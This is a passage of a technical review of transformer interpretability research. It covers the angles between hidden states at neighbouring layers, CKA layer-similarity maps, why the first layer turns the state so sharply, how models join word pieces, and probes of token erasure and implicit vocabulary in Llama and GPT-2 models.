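*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between hidden states at neighbouring layers on a much larger sample, about two million tokens of web text. Its main model was Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers. The first and last layers each turn the hidden state by nearly a right angle, while the 22 layers between them make much smaller turns of similar size. The length of the hidden state also changes a lot at both ends and little in between.

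To find out how many tokens behave like this, the researchers treated each token's 24 angles as one vector and found that these vectors fell into two groups. They then constructed an idealised token for each group. One turns by 90 degrees in the first and last layers and by 0.45 radians (26 degrees) in every layer between. The group that roughly matches this pattern contained about 99.6% of tokens. The other idealised token stops turning after a few layers and turns again only at the end. The tokens they checked in this smaller group were the first tokens of documents, which fits the massive activations described earlier.

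The 0.45 radians is therefore a round figure for a typical middle layer, not a measured average. It corresponds to a state similarity of 0.90. A contribution at right angles to the stream would have to be about 0.48 times the stream's size to turn it that far.

A contribution at right angles to the residual stream always turns it by less than 90 degrees, and comes close to 90 only if it is much longer than the stream. A contribution ten times as long turns the stream by 84 degrees. So the near-zero cosine between contribution and stream that Csordás and colleagues found in Llama's first layer is compatible with the right-angle turn in Pythia's, provided that the first layer adds a vector far longer than the embedding.

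The last layer is harder to reconcile with the positive similarity typical of the second half of the network in Llama and Qwen. A sum of two vectors always points somewhere between them, so the angle between the old state and the layer's contribution is at least as large as the angle by which the stream turns. If the last layer turns the stream by 90 degrees, the similarity between its contribution and the stream can't be positive. Pythia may differ from Llama and Qwen, or the last layer may be an exception within the second half. The measurement could also be responsible. Liu and colleagues take the last hidden state just before the output matrix, and in the Hugging Face software they used, this state has usually already gone through the model's final normalisation. That step rescales coordinates by different learned factors, so it can turn the vector even if the layer contributes nothing.

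Other sizes of Pythia and the Qwen 2.5 models gave similar results. In OPT, an older family from Meta, the last layer doesn't rotate the state much on average. Liu and colleagues suspect that OPT spreads over its last few layers the change that a single layer makes in the other models.

If each of the 22 middle turns came from adding a vector at right angles to the earlier states, the cosine between the first and last of these states would be only about 0.10. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) compared hidden states at all pairs of depths on 1,000 1,024-token passages of web text. Neighbouring states were again highly similar, but the changes accumulated over depth.

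### Maps that divide the network into stages

Researchers often display state similarity as a square map with one cell for every pair of layers, where groups of similar layers stand out as blocks. Before interpreting these blocks as stages of processing, it helps to know what the map would look like without stages.

The idealised stack that Gahtan and colleagues use as a reference provides an answer. Its layers write unrelated contributions, here all of the same typical size. The state after layer *l* is the sum of *l* contributions, and a later state, after layer *m*, contains all of these plus *m* − *l* more. In the formula for CKA, the shared part then gives *l*² in the numerator, while the denominator is *l* times *m*:

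```
CKA(layer l, layer m) = l² / (l · m) = l / m
```

The similarity score is 0.50 between layers 1 and 2, 0.67 between layers 2 and 3, and 0.97 between layers 31 and 32. A similarity map of this stack would show early layers that differ clearly from their neighbours and a broad region of similar layers towards the end. Every layer does the same kind of thing, and similarity rises only because the running sum grows, so each new contribution changes it less.

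*Beyond Adjacent Layers* contains the largest set of real layer-similarity maps, covering thirteen models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. Usama and Jung averaged the hidden states over each of 512 short web texts and computed CKA between all pairs of layers. In representative models, they describe an early block, a large middle block and a late block. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the early and late layers form one group. Layers 0 to 2 resemble layers 19 to 27 more than either set resembles the layers between them.

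Usama and Jung stress that pairs of distant layers with a CKA of at least 0.8 outnumber such pairs of neighbours by 3.6 to 15.9 times. Most of this is a matter of counting, because a 36-layer model has 35 neighbouring pairs and 595 others, which is already a ratio of 17. The counts are more informative when set against the number of possible pairs and against the idealised stack:

| Model | Neighbouring pairs at 0.8 or more | Other pairs at 0.8 or more | Idealised stack (neighbouring, other) |
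|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32 of 35 | 114 of 595 | 32, 87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 27 | 125 of 351 | 24, 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 of 31 | 376 of 465 | 28, 65 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 35 of 35 | 555 of 595 | 32, 87 |

Qwen3-4B has close to the number of similar layer pairs that accumulation alone would produce. Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM3-3B have many more, so something else must be making their layers alike or raising their scores. The small sample may be one cause. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, and by the rule of thumb from the previous section, two unrelated sets of 512 vectors spread evenly over that many dimensions would score about 0.88, which is above the threshold. The baseline for real hidden states is lower, but measuring how much lower would require a corrected score.

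In other maps, the method for setting boundaries partly determines the result. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* divides Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct into layers for understanding, reasoning and producing text. To find where understanding ends, the researchers gave the models the same question in two languages and tracked how similar the two hidden states became. They placed the boundary at the first inflection point in the rise in similarity, which in Llama comes after only two of 32 layers. They then split the reasoning layers into active and idle ones by the similarity between neighbouring layers.

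In Llama, the idle stage begins at layer 20 or 22 on the three logic datasets. The researchers set the cut-off for this stage at a cosine of 0.94 because the values in their tests levelled off at about 0.95. Qwen2 never reached the cut-off on some datasets, and they concluded that it has no idle stage there, though a slightly lower cut-off might have given it one.

They also tested the stages by storing the weights of one stage at a time with lower precision. On a dataset of logical deductions, Llama's accuracy was 43% when they did this to the active reasoning layers and 47% to 49% for the other stages. This gap may reflect the number of layers in each stage rather than their importance. On that dataset, the active stage has 20 layers and the understanding stage has two, and reducing the precision of ten times as many layers would probably do more damage, whatever those layers do.

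*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) divides the layers into three phases, with boundaries set in advance at one quarter and three quarters of the depth. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between layers is 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter. Across the models, it is 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half. In a control with random embeddings, similarity stays above 0.92 at every layer and the phases disappear, so high-dimensional vectors alone don't produce the low similarity in the early layers. The control doesn't show that the boundaries lie at those two depths, since the researchers chose them.

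A different method shows a boundary at a similar depth in GPT-2. In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) estimated the linear map that best turns one layer's vectors into the next layer's, and counted the directions that the map substantially preserves. The number falls from 728 at layer 2 to 323 at layer 3, then climbs steadily to 756 at layer 11, the last one. RoBERTa, a bidirectional model, has no such drop. They also see three phases in their CKA maps, which they call feature extraction, compression and specialization. Their results aren't directly comparable with the others, because they took the vectors after normalisation and before the addition to the residual stream. Their labels for what each GPT-2 layer does, such as "Syntax Analysis", come from earlier work.

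The first token can also distort these maps. Gahtan and colleagues computed CKA between all layers of sixteen models on 10,000 passages of educational web text. In fifteen of the models, hidden states at different depths were more alike than in the idealised stack, with an index of depth 20% to 44% below the reference value. The index for Gemma 3 12B was about 18% above the reference. When they left the first token out of the averages, Gemma also fell below the reference, and Llama 3.1 8B moved from 24% below it to 41% below. Usama and Jung's maps include the first token of every text, and Llama 3.1 8B is one of their thirteen models.

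## Why is similarity near zero in the first layers?

The first layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 70B is almost at right angles to the embedding. Csordás and colleagues take this to mean that the layer mainly gathers context from neighbouring tokens. The embedding of "Bob" contains nothing about the words before it, so information about those words is new, and adding a new feature would give a cosine near zero. Another explanation is that embeddings are short vectors, so the first contributions outweigh them and turn the hidden state sharply, even if the layer removes nothing.

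These explanations concern different measurements. A short embedding leaves residual cosine similarity unchanged, but it lowers state similarity if the contribution is at right angles to the embedding. The contribution's direction matters as well as its length, since even a very long contribution would leave state similarity at 1 if it pointed the same way as the embedding.

In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) wanted to speed up OPT models by predicting which attention heads and neurons each token would need, which is easier if hidden states change slowly. On web text, the hidden states of neighbouring layers in OPT-175B had a cosine of about 0.99 from the second layer on, and the largest change came in the first layer. The cosine between each sublayer's input and its output, however, was generally close to 0, in later layers as well as the first. The first layer differed because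 only there was the output longer than the residual stream it was added to.

Llama 3.1 70B may be the opposite case. Its neighbouring hidden states are highly similar, and if this also holds for the states before and after the first layer, that layer's contribution must be fairly short. For a state similarity of 0.95, it would be about a third as long as the embedding. A near-zero residual cosine can therefore occur with either high or low state similarity.

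### What a cosine near zero can show

A layer with random weights would also add a vector nearly orthogonal to its input, because random vectors in so many dimensions are almost orthogonal. An untrained first layer would therefore score near zero with or without context, so the departures from zero in later layers are what need explaining.

The first layer can oppose or reinforce only the embedding, because the residual stream contains nothing else yet, whereas later layers can also oppose or reinforce what earlier layers added. A similarity near zero makes it unlikely that the first layer removes or amplifies a large part of the embedding on average. But it is equally consistent with a layer that adds context and one that rewrites the token it already has, so researchers have to look at what the layer writes to find out which it does.

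### How a model joins the pieces of a word

The best-studied kind of early context gathering is detokenization, in which a model joins the pieces of a word or name into one representation. Tokenizers split text by statistical criteria, which breaks many words and names into pieces. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian".

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied the process with words that a model can receive either whole or in pieces. "Table" is a single token in Llama 2 7B, but one can also feed the model "ta" followed by "ble". They used the single-token version as the target and scored each split by the cosine similarity between the state at its last piece and the state of the intact word, both at layer 30 of 32 (counting from zero). Splits with higher scores also led to predictions closer to those for the intact word.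 The model's top guess for the next token matched its guess for the intact word 78% of the time in the highest-scoring fifth of splits, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. After "advance" plus "d", one of the failures, the model continued with "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word.

To separate the effects of attention and the MLP, Busigin and Pinter paired a successful split with a failed one that shared a piece. They copied one activation from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far the failed run's final state moved towards the successful word. In one set of 6,409 pairs, the two splits had the same last piece, as in "po" + "or" (successful) and "err" + "or" (failed). The input at the last position was therefore identical, so any difference had to come from the first piece through attention. Copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of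 the gap, more than copying any other single component did.

The other set, of 6,254 pairs, had the same first piece, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Here the second layer's attention output was almost the same in both runs, with an average cosine of 0.95, and copying it closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the MLP output of that layer closed 53%. The process therefore has two steps:

1. Attention carries a signal that identifies the earlier piece to the position of the last piece.
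2. The MLP combines this signal with the last piece's own embedding.

Three of the layer's 32 attention heads carried most of the signal, and together they closed 39% of the gap. Their outputs had an average cosine of only 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word, which is more than chance would usually give in 4,096 dimensions but still nearly orthogonal. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP's output at the last piece from zero up to normal, the score rose steadily from 0.78 to 0.95, and it fell when they scaled the output beyond normal. If the mechanism simply looked up a stored word, the score should have jumped somewhere.

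Two controls make it unlikely that the intervention just disturbs the model. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word closed 1% of the gap in next-token agreement, compared with 42% for the right partner. Copying the second layer's attention output closed about 6% of the gap for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", where nothing needs joining, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

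### The timing problem

In Llama 2 7B, word pieces only start to be joined in the second layer, which is awkward for the context explanation because it is meant to account for the near-zero cosine in the first. Copying a component of the first layer at the last piece had no effect, and Busigin and Pinter conclude that the last position has not yet received anything from the piece before it.

The first layer evidently still does something to the token that later steps depend on. Setting its MLP output to zero at the last piece lowered the score about as much as doing so in the second layer, where the score fell from 0.95 to 0.78. The first layer's attention may also bring in context unrelated to word pieces, which the experiment could not detect.

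Another result suggests that representations contain little of the wider context even after the third layer. At that depth, Busigin and Pinter fitted a single direction that separated successful from failed splits of isolated words. They measured its performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). The AUROC was 0.94 on isolated words and 0.91 on other words in Wikipedia sentences. In deeper layers, the direction from isolated words worked much worse in sentences, presumably because more context had accumulated.

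Longer words take more layers, but not proportionally more. For two-piece words, the state at the last piece contained 80% of what was needed after the third layer. For six-piece words, it reached that level after the seventh. The pieces in between pass information along. Corrupting all of them at once lowered the final score by at most 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words.

The same two steps occurred in all twelve models tested, from eight families, but their speed varied with how the model represents position. Rotary encoding gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens, while older models add a learned vector for each absolute position to the embedding. Counting layers from zero, the six rotary models passed the 80% mark for two-piece words at layers 1 to 3, and the five models with learned positions passed it at layers 5 to 10. BLOOM, which uses a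 third scheme, passed it at layer 5. Busigin and Pinter suspect that attending to the preceding token is harder when a model must first work out relative position from absolute positions, but they haven't tested this.

These words all have a single-token form, because the method needs one for comparison. This excludes rare words, technical terms and most names, for which detokenization probably matters most. The success score also uses the state the model computes for the intact word as the right answer, but the model could represent a split word differently and still process it correctly.

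### Which tokens GPT-2's first layer attends to

A study of GPT-2's weights gives the first layer a larger part. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out what the first attention layer of the 12-layer version tends to attend to, without running the model on any text. This is possible because the input to that layer is simply the token's embedding *e* plus a position vector *p*. The score that determines how much token *i* attends to an earlier token *j* then splits into six terms:

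```
s(i,j) = ( e_i W e_j + p_i W p_j + p_i W e_j + e_i W p_j ) / (σ_i σ_j)
         + ( b e_j + b p_j ) / σ_j
```

*W* and *b* come from the weights of one attention head, and each σ is the scale that normalisation divides out. The first term measures the affinity between two tokens regardless of their positions. In head 7, the two tokens with the highest affinity for the fragment "iens", out of a vocabulary of 50,257, were "sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens" with it. For "Jackson", the top five included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

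Kamoda and colleagues then tested how well high affinity identifies pairs of tokens that often occur together in web text. Head 7 reached an average AUROC of 0.88, and two other heads reached about 0.8. Head 1 scored 0.40 because its affinity is highest between a token and itself. Of the two purely positional terms, one rises steadily towards the current position and the other oscillates. After the softmax, their sum concentrates attention on the last few tokens. On real text, head 7 behaved much as its positional terms predicted, while head 1 attended mostly to the current token.

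Some heads in GPT-2's first layer are set up to attend to the other half of a word, and at least one mainly attends to the current token. But attention scores only determine where a head attends, not the direction of what it writes, so the analysis can't predict the residual cosine. It also doesn't explain how the heads avoid joining a whole-word token to its neighbour.

This result seems to conflict with the slow detokenization that Busigin and Pinter found in two larger models, GPT-2 Large and XL. In those models, copying the entire state after the second layer closed only 2.3% of the gap, and the figure did not reach 80% until layer 7. The findings are compatible if the first layer begins to collect the pieces and later layers finish collecting them. But the models also differ in size, and nobody has run both tests on the same one.

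Models that can look up short token sequences provide indirect evidence that early layers normally combine nearby tokens. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, a module that lets a model fetch stored vectors for these sequences instead of building them up. It worked best when inserted early, at layer 2. Measured by CKA, layers of the model with Engram resembled deeper layers of the model without it, which the paper attributes to skipping the early composition of features. *Lngram* (2026) reports a similar shift of two to three layers in the middle of the network for a related memory. However, a high CKA score doesn't identify what two layers share, and an extra source of information could shift the match for other reasons. The results also show how many layers the memory saves, not the direction of the first layer's contribution.

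### Why the first contribution can be so long

A pre-norm layer reads a normalised copy of the embedding but adds its output to the original. Apart from learned scale factors, normalisation gives the copy a length of about the square root of the number of dimensions. *Deja Vu* (Liu et al.) reports a length of about 110 at every layer of OPT-175B, which has 12,288 dimensions. The original embedding can be far shorter. If it has 4,096 random values with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common starting value, its length is 1.3, while the copy's is 64. The layer then computes its output from a vector 50 times as long as the one it adds that output to.

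*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) works out what this implies before training. Suppose that all weights and embeddings in a model with *d* dimensions start with a standard deviation of *d* to the power −γ. For an MLP with two square weight matrices, the typical lengths are

```
embedding:         d^(1/2 − γ)
normalised copy:   d^(1/2)
MLP output:        d^(1/2) · d^(1/2 − γ) · d^(1/2 − γ) = d^(3/2 − 2γ)
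output/embedding:  d^(1 − γ)
```

The output and the embedding are equal in size at γ = 1. Larger starting weights (a smaller γ) make the output larger than the embedding. In 4,096 dimensions, a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a γ of about 0.47 and an output-to-embedding ratio of roughly 80. Real models start with a lower ratio because the formula leaves out the nonlinearity and many models give their output matrices smaller starting weights. Training can then raise or lower the ratio.

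*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) studies how attention picks up a token's absolute position. It provides some lengths from trained models, based on the hidden state of the special token that opens every text. The last column below adds what state similarity would be if the first contribution were at right angles to the embedding.

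| Model | Length of embedding | Length after first layer | State similarity at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.13 | 19.92 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.14 | 6.02 | 0.02 |

The contribution must be at least 16 times as long as the embedding in the Llama model and about 42 times as long in Mistral, whatever its direction. Context can't be the reason, because the first token can attend only to itself, and its state was identical across all eight prompts.

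However, the opening token represents ordinary tokens poorly. In Llama-3.2-3B, the length of its state reaches 594 by layer 5, counting from zero, and in the middle layers it is about 14 times that of a typical token's state. Some of the early growth may therefore be specific to the opening token. Published plots for ordinary tokens in current models are less informative. Csordás and colleagues cut off relative contribution at 1.5 in their plots for Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and for Qwen 3, so a first layer with a ratio of 2 would look the same as one with a ratio of 20.

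### From the current token to the next

The first layer may also change a token's representation because it starts to predict the next token. A language model can make a crude guess at the next token from the current token alone, which is called a bigram prediction. For example, "Francisco" is a good guess after "San".

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the smallest part of a trained model that can make bigram predictions. They froze the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models and trained a mask to set as many of them as possible to zero while the remaining network still imitated bigram frequencies. In Pythia 1B, keeping 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings was enough for the network's surprisal at each next token to have a correlation of 0.96 with the bigram model's. The first layer's MLP contained more of these weights than any other sublayer. Removing them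 from the full model made it repeat one frequent token, while removing the same number of random weights from the same places had almost no effect.

Chang and Bergen fitted two linear maps to the hidden states of 128,000 tokens at each depth, one back to the embeddings and one forward to the final hidden states. They then measured the median angle by which each map rotates its input. In the full GPT-2 Large, the first layer raised the angle back to the embeddings from 0 to 56 degrees and lowered the angle to the final states from 71 to 46. By this measure, the states were already closer to the output than to the input after one layer.

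The bigram subnetwork reproduced the change. In Pythia 160M, the subnetwork's first layer moved one angle from 0 to 47 degrees and the other from 69 to 35. A random subnetwork of the same size had a much smaller effect. Since the bigram subnetwork's task requires only the current token, a sharp change in the first layer doesn't require context. The full model's first layer could still use context as well as the current token. The angles describe a map fitted to all tokens at once, so they can't be converted into the residual cosine of a single token.

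This account fits Busigin and Pinter's results better than the idea that the early layers gather context. They found that the first layer's MLP matters a lot, even though no information from the preceding word piece has reached it yet.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The simplest test is to feed the model ordinary tokens, each as a separate input, and compute the first layer's residual cosine. Attention can then only return a transformed version of the token's own embedding, so if the cosine is still near zero, context isn't needed to explain it. Ruscio and colleagues ran an equivalent test on the opening token, but they reported lengths rather than cosines. Testing many ordinary tokens would also avoid the opening token's oddities.

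A single token is an unusual input, so a second test should use normal text. One could collect the first layer's contributions to the same token, such as "bank", in thousands of sentences. Their average is the part that depends on the token alone, and the variation around it is the part that depends on context and position. If the average accounts for most of the contributions' squared length, the layer mainly rewrites the current token. The two parts could also have different cosines with the embedding, which a single average cosine would not show.

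Rescaling the embedding in a trained model tests the role of its length, and we can work out part of the result by arithmetic. If we make the embedding longer, normalisation gives the first attention sublayer practically the same input as before, so its output and residual cosine stay the same while its relative contribution falls. The effect on the MLP is harder to predict because its input is the sum of the embedding and the attention output, and the longer embedding makes up more of that sum. If the layer's whole contribution kept its length and stayed at right angles to the embedding, multiplying the opening token's embedding in Llama-3.2-3B by the square root of its 3,072 dimensions would raise state similarity from 0.06 to 0.95.

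Models trained with such embeddings already exist. *Spike No More* (2023) compares ways to prevent sudden jumps in training loss in models of 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters. One of its methods multiplies the embeddings by exactly this factor, and another normalises them before the first layer. No published work seems to directly compare first-layer similarity between such models and conventional ones. That comparison would have to include the lengths of the contributions, since a model trained with long embeddings could learn to add longer vectors in its first layer.

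## Is the input token forgotten?

In GPT-2, the input token seems to vanish from the logit lens almost immediately, but the logit lens only measures directions that the output layer uses. A model could keep the input token in some other direction, where a linear probe trained to recover the token would detect it.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained such probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. For most tokens, the probes' accuracy declines gradually with depth, but at the last token of a name or of a word split into several tokens, it drops sharply within the first few layers. This drop, called token erasure, only measures what a probe can recover, and later work suggests that most of the information is still there.

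### Probes for neighbouring tokens

Each probe takes the hidden state at one position and gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. There are five kinds of probe, one for each offset from −3 to +1. Offset 0 is the current token, −1 is the one before it and +1 is the one after it. For example, at "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probe for offset −1 should give "Star" the highest score.

Feucht and colleagues trained a separate probe for each offset at each depth, from the embedding to the final state before the output matrix. They trained 170 probes per model, and each took six to eight hours. The training text was 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of documents, which is not much for probes of this size. On average, each token in Llama-2-7b's vocabulary of about 32,000 appeared about 13 times, and each token in Llama-3-8b's vocabulary of 128,000 appeared about three times.

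The first test used CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". The researchers kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b, so the names were ones the model had learned. Accuracy for both the current and the preceding tokens fell steeply in the early layers at the last token of these names, but not at the other tokens in the same prompts.

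The second test used multi-token words from 500 Wikipedia articles. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has much to do with the word's meaning. In both models, the last pieces of such words showed the same early drop as the last pieces of names. However, Feucht and colleagues defined words crudely, by splitting the text at spaces, so a word with a comma attached counted as a multi-token word whose last piece was the comma. By this definition, almost a third of the roughly 256,000 tokens were word endings.

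### What could make the probes fail?

Probe accuracy falls steeply at the last token of a multi-token name but much less at the first and middle tokens. The rarity of name pieces probably does not explain this, since having too few training examples should lower accuracy steeply at all of these positions. Being a name does not cause the drop either. When a name is a single token, the probe for offset −1 reads the preceding token almost perfectly, and more reliably than at ordinary tokens. The sharp drop therefore seems to require both that several tokens form a unit and that the model has reached the last one.

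Feucht and colleagues also counted how often the tested token sequences had occurred in the probes' training text. The median was zero for both names and ordinary sequences. The difference remained after they removed the few ordinary sequences that had occurred often.

These controls make an uneven training set an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out that word endings are encoded differently. Suppose the hidden state at the end of "northeastern" represents the whole word. Each word ending in the token "astern" might then have its own direction, and a probe would have to learn separately for each word which token that direction corresponds to. It could not do this for words missing from its training text, and most of the tested sequences were missing from it. Ordinary test sequences were just as new, but if their tokens are encoded the same way in every context, the probe needs to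 have seen only the individual tokens.

### Scoring a sequence by its erasure

If erasure marks the ends of units, it should be possible to find the units by looking for erasure. Feucht and colleagues defined a score for any sequence of *n* tokens, from position *p* to position *q*. Its building block is the fall in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token:

```
δ(t, i) = P(correct token at t + i), read from position t at layer 1
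          − the same probability at layer 9
```

Layers count from zero here, so the comparison starts after the second layer. The erasure score ψ is then

```
ψ = [ δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i) ] / (1 + 2n)
```

where the sum runs over every position *t* in the sequence and the offsets −1 and −2. The sign is plus if the predicted token lies inside the sequence and minus if it lies before the start. A sequence therefore scores highly if its own tokens become harder to read while the tokens before it stay readable.

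Take "Neil Young" in "songs by Neil Young", and treat each word as one token. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Read from | Token to predict | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Fall | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Young | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 | + |
| Young | Neil | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 | + |
| Young | by | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | − |
| Neil | by | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | − |
| Neil | songs | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | − |

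The signed sum is 1.10, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.22. If the probes at "Neil" and "Young" had also lost "by", the score would have been lower, because "by Neil Young" would then look like the unit.

Only two of the five terms lie inside a two-token sequence, so its score can't exceed 0.4 unless the tokens before it become easier to read with depth. But "storm", counted as two tokens, scores 0.716 in the published list for the Pile. Either the probabilities outside the sequence rose a great deal, or the program doesn't implement the formula exactly. In the first case, a high score would partly reflect those gains and not only erasure within the sequence.

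### A vocabulary read from the probes

Feucht and colleagues believe that models have an implicit vocabulary that goes beyond the tokenizer's list and includes units such as words, names and idioms. To extract it, they scored every possible sequence in a document, then repeatedly chose the highest-scoring sequence that did not overlap with those already chosen, until they had covered the whole text. They averaged the scores of each multi-token sequence across the collection of documents and kept the sequences that occurred more than once.

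In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found 1,808 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. On text from the Pile, the share was about 30%. For Llama-3-8b, the method found 892 sequences in the same articles, and only about 5% were multi-token words or names (3% on the Pile).

Recall was very low. The Llama-2-7b list contained less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles, and the Llama-3-8b list about 0.1%. This is partly because a sequence had to occur more than once, but recall also depended heavily on the choice of layer. Replacing layer 9 with layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 reduced recall for Llama-2-7b from 1.6% to 0.2% or 0.3%, while precision hardly changed.

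Some of the remaining sequences are plausible units, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding" for Llama-3-8b. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this model's implicit vocabulary consists of longer expressions because its tokenizer already has four times as many entries. Other sequences are clearly wrong, such as "enn State", which cuts off the first letter of "Penn State". The researchers acknowledge that there is no list of the model's true units to check against. The score is weak evidence for an implicit vocabulary on its own and would be a poor tool for listing one.

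### The word in place of its pieces

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) give better evidence that models form such units. They took the hidden state at the last piece of a multi-token word in Llama-2-7b and inserted it in place of an input embedding in a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. The new prompt contained no other trace of the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced all the original pieces in the right order for 64% of the words.

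Feucht and colleagues' probes recover the pieces poorly in this same model at roughly the same depth. For these words, that one vector must still contain the information needed to name the pieces. The model can work out the spelling from the word, which a linear probe evidently can't do.

Another experiment shows more directly what the new code represents. Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and looked for the input embedding closest to the hidden state at the last piece. From layer 8 on, it was usually the embedding of the original word, and at layer 15 this was true in more than 80% of cases. With misspelled words, the method recovered the correct spelling about 40% of the time. Scoring a probe on whether it recovers "ts" would count such a state as an error, even though the state clearly identifies the word.

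If the state contained only "cats", it would not show how the word was split into tokens, because "c" plus "ats" gives the same word. This hardly matters for normal text, since the tokenizer splits a word the same way whenever it occurs in the same form.

The method failed at every layer for 22.6% of multi-token words. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's inner lexicon. But a hidden state can contain a word without working as an input embedding, so these failures, like a failed probe, don't prove that the word was lost.

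### What attention can still reach

When the probe at "Wars" can no longer read the preceding token, "Star", attention in later layers can still read it at its own position. The current token, "Wars", has no separate position to fall back on, because the probe is already reading the hidden state at its own position. Attention in each layer reads hidden states at that depth, not the original embeddings, so if the identity of "Wars" really disappeared from its hidden state by layer 9, later layers could find it only in copies that other positions had made before then.

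Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models use both kinds of position when they copy text. Some attention heads, called token induction heads, copy one token at a time, while others, called concept induction heads, copy whole words. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", which it receives as "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window" and the concept heads attend to "ane", where the word is complete.

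The concept heads and token heads can work separately. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the concept heads with averages, the model translated less well but could still copy random tokens. When they did the same to the token heads, the model failed to copy random tokens. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, and Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. The exact wording is thus available to the intact model, but through different heads from the meaning.

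Token heads are more common in late layers than concept heads are, so exact token identities must remain readable in at least some hidden states there. But random tokens don't form words, so this result can't show whether "ane" is still readable from its own position.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, come closer to testing this. Each attention head has a matrix that maps what it reads to what it writes, and they summed these matrices for 80 token heads in Llama-2-7b. Applying the sum to the hidden state at a word's last token brings out the word's written form. In the resulting space, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" lands nearest to "dancing". For most such spelling tasks, this works better than the same arithmetic on the raw hidden states. Since the summed matrix is a linear map, some information about written form is still linearly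 readable at the ends of words. But the arithmetic only has to pick the right word out of those in the task, which is far easier than picking the right token out of the 32,000 in the vocabulary.

Taken together, these experiments suggest several reasons why a probe might fail, and each calls for a different test:

| What happened to the token | What could still find it |
|---|---|
| All tokens changed to the same new code | A linear probe trained at that layer |
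| Word endings changed to a code of their own | A linear probe trained only on word endings |
| A code for the whole word replaced the pieces | A nonlinear probe, or asking the model to repeat the word |
| It is readable only at its own position | Attention from a later token |
| No hidden state depends on it any more | Nothing |

Feucht and colleagues' main experiment rules out the possibility in the first row. They trained new probes at every layer, so a rotation common to all hidden states would not affect the results. The experiment does not distinguish between the remaining possibilities.

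### Do other models show it?

The original study covered only two Llama models of similar size and only English. Two later studies looked at many more models, though neither compared word endings with other tokens.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) examined 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. The study used probes to predict a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", from the hidden state at the word's last token. In English, linear probes started at 80% to 100% accuracy and got worse with depth in every group of models. The steepest decline was in Turkish, from 95% to 25%. Accuracy also tended to fall during training in the two models tracked, which suggests that models learn to encode words in a less easily readable form.

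Li and Subramani also tried a probe with a nonlinear hidden layer, which can find information that is still present but encoded differently. It was slightly more accurate at most depths, but its accuracy still declined. This is only mild evidence that the information is lost, because the hidden layer had just 64 units to represent many different words. In a control where each word form had a random label, the nonlinear probe's advantage was larger than on the real task. They take this to mean that some of its extra accuracy came from memorisation.

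*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a probe could identify the current token from the hidden state in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and in two models designed to represent whole texts. The probe maps this state linearly into the space of input embeddings and picks the best match. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, reached its lowest point around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before falling again near the end.

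In all but one of these models, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Earlier positions have no access to the current token, so they can give later layers at most a guess at its identity from context. Unless better guessing explains the recovery in later layers, the token's identity must have been in the hidden state all along, in a form the probe in the middle layers couldn't read.

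Something similar may happen with spelling. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) uses linear probes to study what models represent about a word's letters, and notes that late layers may in part be making existing information linearly readable rather than adding more.

### Can the input be recovered exactly?

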